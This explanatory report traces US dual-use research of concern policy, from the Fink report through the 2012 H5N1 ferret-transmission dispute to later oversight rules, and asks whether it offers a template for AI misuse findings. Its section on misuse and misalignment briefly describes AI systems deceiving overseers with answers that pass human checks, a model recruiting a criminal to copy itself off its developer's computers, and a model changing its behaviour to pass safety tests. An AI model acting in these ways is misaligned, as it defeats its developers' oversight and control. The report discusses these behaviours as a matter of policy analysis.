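# Dual-use research of concern policy as a template for handling AI misuse findings

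## What is dual-use research of concern, and what would make it a template?

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a US biosecurity policy term for life sciences research that scientists can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The research itself is legitimate. An experiment on how a virus spreads may help health officials prepare for an epidemic but may also help someone start one. US officials began working on oversight of such research after the anthrax letters of 2001. They wrote their first binding policy during a dispute over bird flu experiments in 2012 and last replaced the rules in July 2026.

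AI developers now report similar findings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, recorded that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. People who make such findings have done nothing wrong, but someone else could cause the feared harm, and a detailed account of the finding might help that person. Biologists and officials had already been arguing about this kind of problem for two decades. Whether AI officials can use any of their work depends first on what they had built.

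### Two meanings of "dual use"

The phrase "dual use" is older than DURC and has two senses, which people often confuse. One comes from export control. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. A precision machine tool that can shape car parts or missile parts is a typical example. The government uses export licenses to control who receives such items.

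In research, "dual use" refers to knowledge. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) presents this meaning alongside the one used in arms control, explaining that the techniques biologists use to understand life processes for the sake of health could also help hostile governments and individuals create new biological weapons. Licensing is poorly suited to this problem. The council's committee called it futile to imagine that anyone could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens and techniques the way governments restrict fissile material. Well over 10,000 life science journals were in print, and high school students were already doing experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that has been cut and rejoined). The committee also did not think anyone could separate proper from improper research in advance, since many methods for developing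 live vaccines also have offensive applications.

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) makes the same distinction, contrasting a civil-military dilemma with a dilemma of high risk and high benefit, before proposing that governments extend the DURC approach to AI. The distinction matters for tracing influence because the term "dual use" alone doesn't show whether the writer of an AI policy took it from export lawyers or from biologists.

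### The Fink report

A committee that the National Academies convened at the request of Congress gave the research sense of "dual use" a policy program. Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the committee, which met between April 2002 and January 2003. Its book is usually called the Fink report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, an undated teaching text, ranks it as the most influential document on biosecurity since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

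The executive summary of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* describes two dangers, that someone might steal a dangerous organism from a laboratory and that someone might use published results to make a new one. Congress had already acted on theft, with laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register certain pathogens, called "select agents", and barred some people from possessing them. But according to the report, no national or international body had the authority to evaluate a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before it took place.

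To fill that gap it named seven kinds of experiment that deserve scrutiny, which it called experiments of concern. They are experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen easier to transmit;
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects;
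- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list triggered discussion, but a listed experiment could still go ahead. The committee limited the list to microbes and expected later bodies to widen it.

Existing bodies would handle the review. A researcher would mark on a form that a project might fall under one of the seven headings and send it to the university's institutional biosafety committee, a local panel that already checked recombinant DNA work. About 400 such panels had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most reviews would end there. Hard cases would go to an NIH advisory committee on recombinant DNA, and possibly to the NIH director, who could refuse permission. The proposal put the check at this early stage because researchers share results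 in conference talks and conversations with colleagues long before a journal receives them.

The committee relied on scientists and journals to police publication themselves. It endorsed a Reagan-era directive under which the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government formally classifies those it needs to control. It feared that a vague middle category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology would scare researchers away from defensive work. The committee also asked for a national advisory board to keep the list current and advise on difficult cases.

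### The board and its first case

The Department of Health and Human Services chartered that board in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The charter provided for up to 25 voting members from outside the federal government, including experts in biology, law and security, according to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a report for Congress (Shea 2007). Officials from the agencies that fund or conduct biological research sat on the board without a vote. Nearly all of the twelve responsibilities listed in the charter were to develop criteria, make recommendations or give advice. The board first met on June 30 and July 1, 2005.

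The board's first hard case came within three months. Two teams had papers in press on the 1918 influenza virus, which killed an estimated 50 million people. One, in *Nature*, completed the virus's gene sequence, and the other, in *Science*, described a reconstruction of the virus. Shortly before publication, the Secretary of Health and Human Services asked the board for its opinion. The members all agreed that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked *Science* to run an editorial on the security questions beside the paper.

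In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005), Fauci and Gerberding defended the decision on behalf of the two federal health agencies they directed. They wrote that the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them. They also expected the results to help scientists spot dangerous changes in H5N1, the bird flu then spreading in Asia. *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 Scientific American feature that first ran in *Nature*, reports that Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, was less comfortable in hindsight. He said he wished the board had taken more time, because of the effect the decision could have had on policy.

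The episode also showed how little power the board had over journals. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, complained of an "11th-hour intervention" and wrote that he would have published the paper against the board's advice unless the government had classified it. Shea points out that *Nature* is a British journal, so it might have published the companion paper whatever the American board recommended. Earlier in 2005, another journal had published a paper on how botulinum toxin might contaminate the milk supply, despite objections from the department that ran the board.

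### The definition, and the proposals of 2007

In 2007 the board published its main proposal for overseeing dual-use research. The proposal defined DURC as research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that could be "directly misapplied by others" to threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel.

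Several of these words limit the definition. "Reasonably anticipate" covers dangers that a scientist can foresee without being certain of them, but not every remote possibility. "Directly" excludes results that would need much more work before they could hurt anyone. Without such limits, the category would be too broad. Patterson (2012), the NIH official responsible for science policy, concedes in the talk *Dual Use Research of Concern* that most life sciences research could count as dual use in the loose sense. "Of concern" restricts the category to research with the highest potential for ready misuse.

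The words "by others" deserve the most attention here. They place the bad intention outside the laboratory. The definition assumes an honest researcher, a piece of knowledge, and a third person who takes the knowledge and does harm with it. The 2012 policy that Patterson presented dropped "by others" and required a "significant threat with broad potential consequences", but it kept "misapplied", and misapplication still needs somebody to do the applying. (Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote different wording, about research that could be "directly diverted", and state that the board adopted it in 2007. The board's own text reads as above.)

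The definition came with a procedure that relied on local self-governance. Researchers would assess their own projects first, their institutions would review the ones that raised concern, and the federal government would supply guidelines. Shea, writing as the board finished its drafts, explained that a narrow definition would miss the cases that matter, while a broad one would cover too many projects for a central office to review, so local assessment was needed to spread the work. Critics replied that researchers and their universities have a stake in their own projects and would tend to approve them too easily. Arms control advocates added that laboratories followed existing guidelines unevenly and that those guidelines carried no clear penalties.

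The proposals went largely unheeded, so neither side found out who was right. Scientific American attributes this to scientists' resistance to cumbersome new practices. David Fidler, a scholar of international law, told the magazine that people worried about the threats, but when the time came to regulate research, "we tended to back off". Officials returned to the board's ideas only when two laboratories submitted papers on H5N1 viruses that could spread between mammals. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the federal policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 back through the NSABB to the Fink report. The neglect was therefore temporary, but for about five years biosecurity had a name for the problem and an advisory board, with almost no requirements for laboratories to act.

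### Misuse and misalignment

AI safety researchers separate two ways in which an AI system can do harm, and the words "by others" fit only one of them.

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system as a tool. The example in Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper from Google DeepMind, is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The system may be working exactly as its user wishes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the point schematically:

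$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the system, and $X$ is whatever outside access the two have, such as tools or information. The result is what the user can do with the system's help. AI policy writers call the gap between that result and what the same person could do with other tools, such as a search engine, "uplift". The formula is a sketch, and nobody can put numbers into it, but it shows what an evaluator of misuse has to estimate.

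Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues describe a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has information showing they are wrong. No hacker is involved, and the user may be well-meaning. Their definition is narrower than the general one because it covers only harm that the system causes "knowingly", but they read that word very broadly, to include biases learned in training.

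Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy it off its developer's computers. But official assessments already separate the two. Bengio and colleagues list biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and they list loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, under malfunctions.

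As defined, misuse looks much like DURC. The developer corresponds to the researcher, the model or test result corresponds to the publication, and the malicious user is the "other". This is an inference from the wording and does not establish who borrowed from whom. Misalignment involves no such third party. Its closest equivalent in biology is probably the laboratory accident, which the Fink committee left to older safety rules. Even that comparison is loose, because a misaligned model, unlike an escaped virus, might change its behavior to pass a safety test.

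### What a template would have to contain

In this report, a policy template is a ready set of five things that officials can apply to a new finding. The table shows what each contributes and how far biosecurity had got with it by the end of 2007.

| Part | What it gives an official | Biosecurity at the end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A shared name for this kind of finding | "Dual-use research of concern" |
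| Test | A way to decide whether a given finding qualifies | The NSABB definition and lists of experiments |
| Procedure | The next steps, in order | Review by researcher and institution, proposed but not required |
| Responsible body | Someone who must receive the finding and answer for the decision | The NSABB, with power to advise only |
| Means of enforcement | A cost for ignoring the procedure | No penalty specific to DURC |

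AI policy can adopt some parts of dual-use research policy without the others. An AI company might use the vocabulary without the procedure, or a government might send AI findings to an office that already handles pathogens without adopting any of the biologists' tests. Shared vocabulary is much weaker evidence that an AI policy was modeled on dual-use policy than a shared office with staff and a budget.

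The claim to test has two parts. The first is that when AI developers began to report that their models might help people make biological weapons, officials could draw on terms, tests, procedures and agencies left over from the DURC disputes. The second is that officials had nothing comparable for findings of misalignment, and that this helps to explain why governments handled those findings differently.

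There are good reasons to doubt the first half. DURC policy never gained authority over AI models, so any inheritance had to come through imitation, or through people and offices that took on new work. Fear of biological weapons is also much older than the Fink report. Governments already had export controls, an international treaty and counterterrorism agencies, and these might have brought AI findings to the same offices even without DURC policy. A borrowing counts as documented when an AI policy cites a biosecurity policy or reuses its text, or when a government assigns AI findings to an existing biosecurity office. If two procedures are merely similar, the borrowing is only inferred, because people who face similar problems often reach similar answers independently.

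## What happened when two laboratories made H5N1 spread between ferrets?

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. Human cases are rare, and nearly all have come from close contact with poultry, but the disease is often fatal. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human infections and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report. Nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread easily from person to person.

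In 2006 an NIH expert panel named this question a research priority, and NIH then funded several teams to work on it. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, told Scientific American that its members had focused closely on laboratory safety, but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

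By 2011 both teams had produced viruses, derived from H5N1, that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people because influenza behaves in some similar ways in both. The results showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but not how likely this was in nature or how the viruses would behave in humans. Experts whom WHO later assembled in Geneva noted these limits in a report reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They added that neither team had designed its study to measure how severe the disease was or how readily it spread.

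The two studies carried different levels of risk. Keim, by then the NSABB's acting chair, explained why at an April 2012 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). Kawaoka's team had built on a less virulent virus, a common precaution when biologists give a pathogen a new property. Fouchier's team had worked directly with wild H5N1. The main factual dispute in the case became how deadly Fouchier's altered virus remained.

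### The advice to redact

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. He called part of it "very bad news" and said someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Counterterrorism officials in Europe and the United States took notice. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

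Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, recalls in *H5N1* that the White House's National Security Staff saw the manuscripts and took its concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the board for advice. On October 12 eight members received copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The other voting members soon joined the review, and over five and a half weeks the board exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

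On November 21 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. It had never before recommended restricting a paper. The department adopted the advice and announced it on December 20, but neither the authors nor the editors had to follow it. The board was less united than the announcement suggested. Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, told senators that the members had unanimously opposed full publication but had split over whether to recommend redaction instead.

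The members explained their reasoning in *Science* at the end of January. They thought the result alone would be enough to warn health officials, while the methods might help some person, group or government make similar viruses. Redaction seemed to preserve most of the benefit and remove much of the danger. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first feared a slippery slope toward censorship, but he changed his mind when he saw how easily others might repeat the work. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher and fellow member, stressed that publication was irreversible, whereas the board could always release withheld details later.

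On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals, and any work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other federal agencies agreed to observe it. Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded both teams, told the Senate committee that he had encouraged the scientists to stop. NSABB members compared the moment to 1975, when biologists who had paused their own recombinant DNA experiments met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The pause lasted a year, until January 2013.

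### Why redaction failed

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17 to read both papers in full and in redacted form. Most were academic flu researchers, according to Scientific American. They concluded that redaction was unworkable for these papers and preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because neither team had used new methods and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. The ease of the work had persuaded Casadevall to support redaction, whereas these participants treated a similar observation as a reason against it. The two arguments are compatible if they concern different people, since a redacted paper might still slow down someone with little expertise.

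The practical problems were harder to solve. The board's advice depended on a way to send the details only to people who needed them, including health officials in countries where H5N1 circulated, but no such system existed. The Congressional Research Service listed what the government would have had to decide: which findings to restrict, who would store them, how to judge requests for access, and what penalty would stop a recipient from passing them on. It was also unclear who could make these decisions. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that one study came from a Dutch laboratory, one of the journals was international, and no authority was able and willing to decide on distribution for both studies.

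Export law was another obstacle. American rules exempt "fundamental research" from export licensing, but government-sponsored work loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Researchers could then need a license to send controlled details abroad or to share them with a foreign colleague in an American laboratory. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, wrote to a congressman that officials had found serious legal and procedural hurdles to sharing the full papers with selected scientists in time, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board that freedom-of-information laws in other countries also made sharing harder, presumably because a foreign agency that held the details might have to release them on request.

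The last obstacle to redaction was diplomatic. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses and receive part of the benefits from studying them. Both teams had obtained their original samples through an earlier WHO network. In countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redaction looked like withholding results from the people most at risk. Officials feared that those countries would share fewer viruses in response, which would make a natural pandemic harder to anticipate.

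By late March the board understood that it could only recommend publishing a paper in full or not at all. Keim and several other members still thought controlled access would have been best, so the votes that followed did not mean the board had rejected redaction in principle.

### The votes of March 29 and 30

The board met at NIH on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. Members read them for two hours, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publication of Fouchier's on condition that he clarify some of the science.

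NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the test the board's members applied. They supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority concluded that the data were not "immediately enabling". The changes described in the papers did not appear to them to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so a malicious reader would still have to discover something important.

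The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data were immediately and directly enabling. They accepted his claim that the virus spread through the air, and it seemed to them no less harmful than the wild strain he had started from. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had started from a milder virus. The two sides used much the same test but disagreed about whether Fouchier's virus had become less dangerous.

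There was limited evidence on how deadly the airborne virus was. Keim told the Senate committee that the experiments had involved relatively few ferrets, so some of the data were inconclusive. Fauci said the public had wrongly believed that the airborne virus killed the animals that caught it. But Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, testified that the virus did kill ferrets when researchers put it directly into their airways, as wild H5N1 does. He had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in people. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publication, said nothing new at the meeting had convinced him that the virus was weaker. According to Keim, even the 12 members in the majority were uneasy about the uncertainty.

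The members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to help officials monitor wild viruses and choose strains for vaccine stockpiles. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. Inglesby made a similar argument to the senators, adding that officials would cull infected flocks whichever mutations they found. Fauci answered that basic research usually produces benefits gradually. Inglesby agreed about research in general but thought work this dangerous needed a stronger justification, and its defenders had been promising urgent practical benefits.

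Although 12 members voted for publication, the board said that Fouchier's paper should leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. It also urged the government again to create a system of controlled access, because it expected other findings soon that journals should not publish openly.

It is hard to know what changed the members' minds. Between November and March they received revised papers, new unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified assessment, and redaction ceased to be an option. The Congressional Research Service noted that the board never explained how much weight it gave each factor. Keim thought the classified briefing had a great effect. Many members left it believing that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have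 bad political consequences. But he admitted that they had to take this largely on faith, since they could not examine the evidence.

The department accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned their own assessment, which favored full publication. They announced that they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper or giving access only to selected readers.

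### Complaints about the process

Osterholm, who had voted against Fouchier's paper, sent NIH a six-page letter of complaint two weeks after the meeting, and it soon leaked. He wrote that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012), published by his own research center, describes his objections. He said that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also said that nobody from frontline H5N1 control had tested the claim that the data would improve surveillance. He called the classified briefing incomplete and "useless", partly because it had not covered careless researchers who might copy the experiments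 without proper precautions.

Patterson rejected these charges on behalf of NIH, as CIDRAP News reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda on March 21 and sent no comments, and that NIH had no record of him suggesting other speakers. She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and WHO had represented surveillance work, and that many members had told her they found the briefing thorough. This answers some of the complaint about the agenda, but not really the complaint about interested experts. To that, Patterson replied that the board members were themselves experts, chosen to give impartial advice.

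Keim partly agreed with Osterholm. He told the senators that the witness list had been biased because the main speakers were the researchers who wanted to publish. But he thought experienced scientists could allow for that. Relman, who was less satisfied, told Scientific American that the process had felt unbalanced and that he had not had enough time to assess new data that had not yet been peer reviewed.

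The board's structure also created a conflict of interest. NIH had paid for both studies, managed the board, and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in voting to publish both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would retaliate "preposterous". There is no evidence that the conflict changed a vote. Still, Ehrlich concluded that the government should replace the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and could call its own meetings. The agency that had funded a project would have only a limited part in discussing it.

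### The Dutch export license

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials had wanted to stop the paper, but their only legal tool was an export license. European Union rules against the spread of weapons cover listed pathogens and related technical information, and the government decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for the license because he did not want to set a precedent. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, CIDRAP News reported. After officials, scientists and security experts met in The Hague on April 23, he applied under protest, and the government granted the license on April 27. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) quotes the official announcement, which listed the NSABB's nonbinding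 advice and the American decision to follow it among the reasons for the legally binding Dutch decision.

Erasmus then sued to challenge the requirement. The European rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that his study qualified because he was trying to understand how the virus spreads, although he had also defended the work as having practical value for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled against Erasmus. It held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). Fouchier pointed out that the ruling would not affect his plans for H7N9, a bird flu that had emerged in China that year, because the European list did not include it.

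An appeals court annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015. (Arms Control Law dates the decision to July 15, while a Dutch presentation hosted by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021), gives June 22.) The judges reasoned that Erasmus had already received its license and so had nothing to sue over. They did not decide whether a government may demand a license for a scientific paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the requirement still stood.

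Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch export office could punish someone who ignored it. But its rules depended on whether information crossed a border, and van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally have needed a license. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent independent commission to advise scientists throughout a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

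### Why nobody raised the alarm earlier

Both projects had run for years before anyone asked the NSABB about them, although officials already had descriptions of the problem. Keim thought the experiments matched at least two of the seven kinds on the Fink report's list, since the researchers had deliberately changed which animals the virus could infect and made it easier to transmit. The NSABB's 2007 definition was also available. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity adopted in 2007. Van der Bruggen said Fouchier had used the code when he began the H5N1 work and believed he was complying with it. The code was meant to make scientists think about misuse, but it did not provide a way to judge whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

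Holdren explained that when the two teams applied for money, NIH screened research in its own laboratories for dual-use problems but had no required procedure for screening outside projects. Reviewers examined the proposals several times without being asked to look for such problems. NIH did not know that the results had dual-use implications until the researchers submitted their papers, the Congressional Research Service found, and by then the only decision left was whether to publish.

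The dispute prompted the government to create the missing procedure. On March 29, during the board's two-day meeting, it released a policy requiring federal agencies to look for DURC in the research they fund. NSABB cited the "urgency of the recent deliberations" as one basis for the policy. Keim welcomed the move toward earlier review, but he noticed that the new rules did not require a reviewer with no stake in the research.

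## What procedures did US policy create between 2012 and 2026?

The March 2012 policy made federal agencies alone responsible for identifying DURC. Over the next fourteen years, officials gave universities part of that responsibility, stopped funding some virus experiments after a run of laboratory accidents, and resumed funding them under a separate review. They then merged the rules and finally banned federal funding for the work they considered most dangerous. All of these measures relied on agencies' power to set conditions on the research they funded, so a company or institute that took no federal money stayed largely outside the rules.

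The table gives the main rules in order. It leaves out the funding pause of October 2014, which stopped spending without creating a review.

| Rules | What triggers review | Who reviews | Who decides | Cost of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | One of 15 agents plus one of seven effects | Funding agency | Funding agency | No specific penalty |
| September 2014 | The same | Researcher, then a university committee | University identifies DURC; agency approves the safety plan | Loss of present or future funding |
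| 2017 (P3CO) | Likely creation, transfer or use of an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Panel in the federal department | Funding agency | Whatever the grant terms provide |
| May 2024 | A longer list of agents, or a possible pandemic pathogen | Researcher, university committee, agency | Funding agency | Loss of present or future funding |
| July 2026 | Any agent, if one of seven outcomes could seriously harm society | Researcher, university committee, one federal review body | Funding agency, except where the ban applies | Loss of funding for up to five years; possible fraud liability |

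### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) is only four pages long, and its trigger is narrow. A project came under review if it involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins, or "agents", and if researchers aimed to produce one of seven effects or could reasonably expect to. The agents include highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, Ebola, anthrax, plague, foot-and-mouth disease and both forms of the smallpox virus. All 15 were already select agents, so laboratories that held them had registered with the government. The effects were work that:

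- makes the agent more harmful;
- disrupts immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
- makes the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or helps it escape detection;
- makes the agent more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disseminate;
- changes which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
- makes a host population more susceptible;
- recreates an eradicated or extinct agent from the list.

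Officials had adapted the list of experiments from the Fink committee's seven, leaving out weaponization and adding the last two items. Agencies used the lists to identify projects for review, but a project that met both conditions counted as DURC only if the agency judged that it also fit the definition.

The funding agency's own staff went through proposals and progress reports, picked out the projects that matched both lists, decided which were DURC, and weighed risks against benefits. Each agency had 60 days to report how many matching projects it had, and 90 days to report how many were DURC and what it planned to do about them. The reports went to the president's assistant for homeland security and counterterrorism, and agencies then updated them twice a year.

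For each DURC project, the agency worked out a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. They could change the design of the experiment, add safety or security measures, check whether existing drugs and vaccines worked against the altered agent, or agree on how and when to communicate the results. If the agency could not change the terms of a grant that was already running, it asked the institution to adopt the measures voluntarily.

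When no plan could reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily, classify the research, or refuse or end its funding. Voluntary redaction was failing in the H5N1 case that same week, and officials had added a footnote warning that export law might apply if publication was restricted. The main new power was withholding money. Fouchier's experiments would have met both conditions, so under these rules NIH should have noticed them years before a journal received the manuscript.

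Federal agencies still knew only what researchers told them. The policy did not require universities to look for dual-use research of concern themselves, and it set no penalty for scientists who failed to report a worrying result.

### University committees join the review

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) filled that gap with a second policy, released on September 24, 2014. It took effect a year later and applied to institutions that received federal money for life sciences research and worked with any of the 15 agents. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains the rules and the arguments that shaped them.

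Under the 2014 rules, a project's lead scientist, or principal investigator, checked the work against both lists and referred any match to an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people. A university could use its existing biosafety committee for this. The committee decided whether the project was DURC and had 30 days to notify the government of its finding either way. If the project was DURC, the university had 90 days from that decision to send the funding agency a draft risk mitigation plan, and the agency had 60 days to approve a final version. The research was not supposed to go ahead until the plan was approved, which could take about five months. After that, the committee reviewed the plan every year.

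The scope caused the most disagreement. OSTP had asked the public whether to include weakened strains, individual genes from the listed agents and experiments done only on computers. Of the 18 comments on widening the scope, 11 preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one. One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that produced one of the seven effects. OSTP kept only the full-strength forms of the 15 agents because this kind of review would be new to many institutions, and it promised to revisit the scope later. A university could review other research if it wanted to, but ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies, notes that these reviews fell outside federal oversight.

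Universities also won a later deadline for review. OSTP had asked whether they should review proposals before sending them to an agency, and eight of the 13 comments on this point objected that most proposals never receive funding, so much of the effort would be wasted. The final policy required the review by the time the research began. This is a reasonable way to avoid unnecessary reviews, but by then an agency may already have committed its money and the scientists may have settled their plans.

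Commenters also complained that the draft included little about enforcement. OSTP clarified that an institution could have its funding suspended, limited or ended for noncompliance, and could lose future grants. An institution had to certify its compliance when it applied for funding. The institution, not its review committee, was responsible for compliance.

### The accidents and the funding pause of 2014

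By the time OSTP released the institutional policy, public worry had moved from misuse to accidents. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its workers might have come into contact with live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The White House announced the institutional policy in *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, which cited the "recent series of lab incidents" as a reason for stronger oversight.

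None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. But critics such as Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that if some of the country's best-equipped laboratories could mishandle ordinary pathogens, a laboratory could also lose control of a virus that researchers had deliberately made more transmissible, which might cause a pandemic. In July 2014, Lipsitch and other scientists called for a halt to such experiments until someone had properly weighed their risks and benefits. Many virologists replied that a halt would also stop useful work on vaccines and surveillance, and that their own laboratories had far stricter safeguards than the ones in the news.

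On October 17, 2014, the government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases that coronaviruses cause.) The government also asked researchers with existing grants to pause such experiments voluntarily. NIH halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them resume, some because they were developing animal models for testing treatments.

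The pause applied to research that might make a virus more dangerous, even without the potential for misuse that the DURC definition requires. The same research can carry both risks, since a paper on how to make a virus more transmissible can help an attacker and the virus itself can escape. But the risks call for different remedies, because redacting or classifying the paper doesn't prevent a laboratory leak.

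During the pause, the NSABB worked on a replacement, using a risk and benefit assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. In May 2016 the board advised that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra review, and that the government should judge those projects before funding them.

### P3CO: review before funding

In January 2017 OSTP turned this advice into guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", or P3CO. The guidance defined the pathogens it covered by their properties instead of listing them. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be highly transmissible, to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and the guidance also exempted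 surveillance and vaccine development.

Proposals for research that was reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen went to a panel in the federal department above the funding agency. The panel applied eight criteria, including that the pathogen be a credible source of a future human pandemic, that no equally effective and safer method be available, that the laboratory be able to do the work safely, that the likely benefits justify the risks, and that the research be ethically justifiable. The panel made a recommendation, and the funding agency made the final decision.

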